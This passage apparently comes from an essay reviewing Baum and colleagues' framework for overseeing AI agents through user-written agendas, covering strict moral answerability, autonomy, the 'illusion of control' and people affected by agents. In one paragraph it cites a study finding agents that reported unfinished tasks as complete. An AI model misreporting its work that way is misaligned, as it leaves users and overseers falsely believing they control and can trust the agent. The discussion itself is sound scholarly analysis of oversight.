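- *Considerations.* Supervising students matters more than publicity, even when a journalist asked first.
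- *Escalation triggers.* The agent must ask her when it is unsure, or when it has declined three students in a week.

The escalation triggers restore ordinary oversight at moments she has chosen in advance. The considerations are reasons to weigh, and they allow exceptions. For instance, the agent may normally decline unexpected media requests, but perhaps not one from a journalist who is a long-standing collaborator.

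Because nobody could foresee every such case, Baum and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which the user writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and the user then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The technology has to let her express reasons with their exceptions, compare long series of actions with the agenda, and make changes that take effect quickly. Inspection may also teach her about her own values. For example, she might not write down how much she values supervising students until she sees how many the agent has turned away.

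### Responsibility without fault

Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. The group leader had written a sensible agenda and checked the agent's work carefully. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because she made no misjudgment that she should correct.

Baum and colleagues disagree, following earlier work by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Her role obliged her to guard against leaks, and she had the opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, even if she could not have foreseen this one. She therefore owes the people affected an explanation, whether or not she was at fault. They call this *strict moral answerability*. It differs from blame, which is appropriate only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

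If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider is answerable as well. Baum and colleagues argue that one party's greater responsibility need not reduce that of the others, so both parties can owe a full explanation for the same leak.

A user who must answer for an agent she was not watching, even when she is not at fault, looks rather like a new moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues can reply that they ask her for reasons before anyone blames her, and that they hold the provider answerable for technical failures. The distinction between answering for an agent and taking the blame for it is sound in theory, but Elish's cases suggest that the public may not respect it after a serious accident. Wagner raised a similar concern about an "ethical knob", a proposed dial that would let drivers choose in advance how selfishly their car should behave. The knob would give drivers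 control that better matched their liability, but it would also keep attention on them as the people to hold liable.

### Does an agenda preserve self-determination?

Baum and colleagues argue for oversight on grounds of control and responsibility, not personal autonomy. They use "autonomy" to mean the agent's system autonomy, which they want to preserve because it is the reason for using an agent at all. Showing that oversight benefits the user's self-determination would require a further argument.

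People govern their lives largely through plans and standing commitments, and seldom decide each small matter as it arises. A group leader who settles what matters to her, leaves the scheduling to an AI agent and changes its instructions when she disagrees with the results may control her working life better than one who answers two hundred messages herself. On this view, writing a good agenda would do more for her autonomy than approving every message.

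But Baum and colleagues build the agenda from reasons that her roles give her, which apply whether or not they motivate her, so it is more than a record of what she wants. If she decided to supervise fewer students to finish a book, the agenda's default would still favour the students, because supervising them is part of her job. That may be the right result, but it protects her students and her university more than her self-determination. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that employers, funders and regulators may dictate parts of the agenda, in which case she passes on constraints she did not write.

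Another obstacle, Baum and colleagues warn, is that inspecting and revising an agenda takes sustained attention. They say the arrangement will fail if nobody supports the user. Many people would probably accept whatever agenda came with the product, so the provider would set most of the terms even though the user could change any of them.

Baum and colleagues worry most about an *illusion of control*, in which written agendas and inspection records look like oversight even when they change nothing the agent does. They argue that their requirements make this illusion easier to recognise, but admit that the requirements do not prevent it. Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tested agents in live use and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete. A user who trusted such a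 report would wrongly believe that she was in control.

Luck is also a problem, because an agenda written under uncertainty may or may not cover the case that arises. Baum and colleagues answer that the user owes an explanation either way, and that bad luck may excuse her from blame. This is a reasonable answer about responsibility, but it does not help her if the agent has already turned down an invitation she would have accepted.

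They conclude that if high-risk agents need oversight set in advance and current technology cannot support it, organisations should postpone using those agents. They consider their framework compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but leave open whether using the agents anyway would break the law.

### People whom the agent affects

The student whose meeting the agent declined did not choose the agent or write its agenda. For him, the group leader's oversight raises the same difficulty as the bank employee's, because someone else controls the system that affects his plans.

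Baum and colleagues do give him a claim to an explanation from the group leader, because her role obliges her to supervise him. She owes him one even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent turned him away. Baum and colleagues also want people affected by an agent to contribute when the user inspects its work. If she listens to him and changes the agenda, he has influenced how the agent will treat him in future.

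An explanation gives him less than a chance to contest the agent's action, and it may come after his thesis deadline. Baum and colleagues do not settle the question of compensation. They also say that people can challenge an agent's actions only if institutions recognise their right to do so and they have the resources to use it, neither of which an agenda provides. Someone not covered by any of the group leader's roles may have no claim. For example, if a stranger writes to ask about a research post and the agent deletes the message, it is unclear whether the group leader owes him an answer.

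The framework covers one human user with one or more agents. Baum and colleagues exclude cases in which several people share oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or the user is an institution. They therefore do not say who must answer if the student's agent negotiates with hers and the two settle on a date after his deadline. The loan applicant can use the framework to supervise the agent that looks for her loan, but the framework does not yet cover the bank that decides whether to grant the loan.
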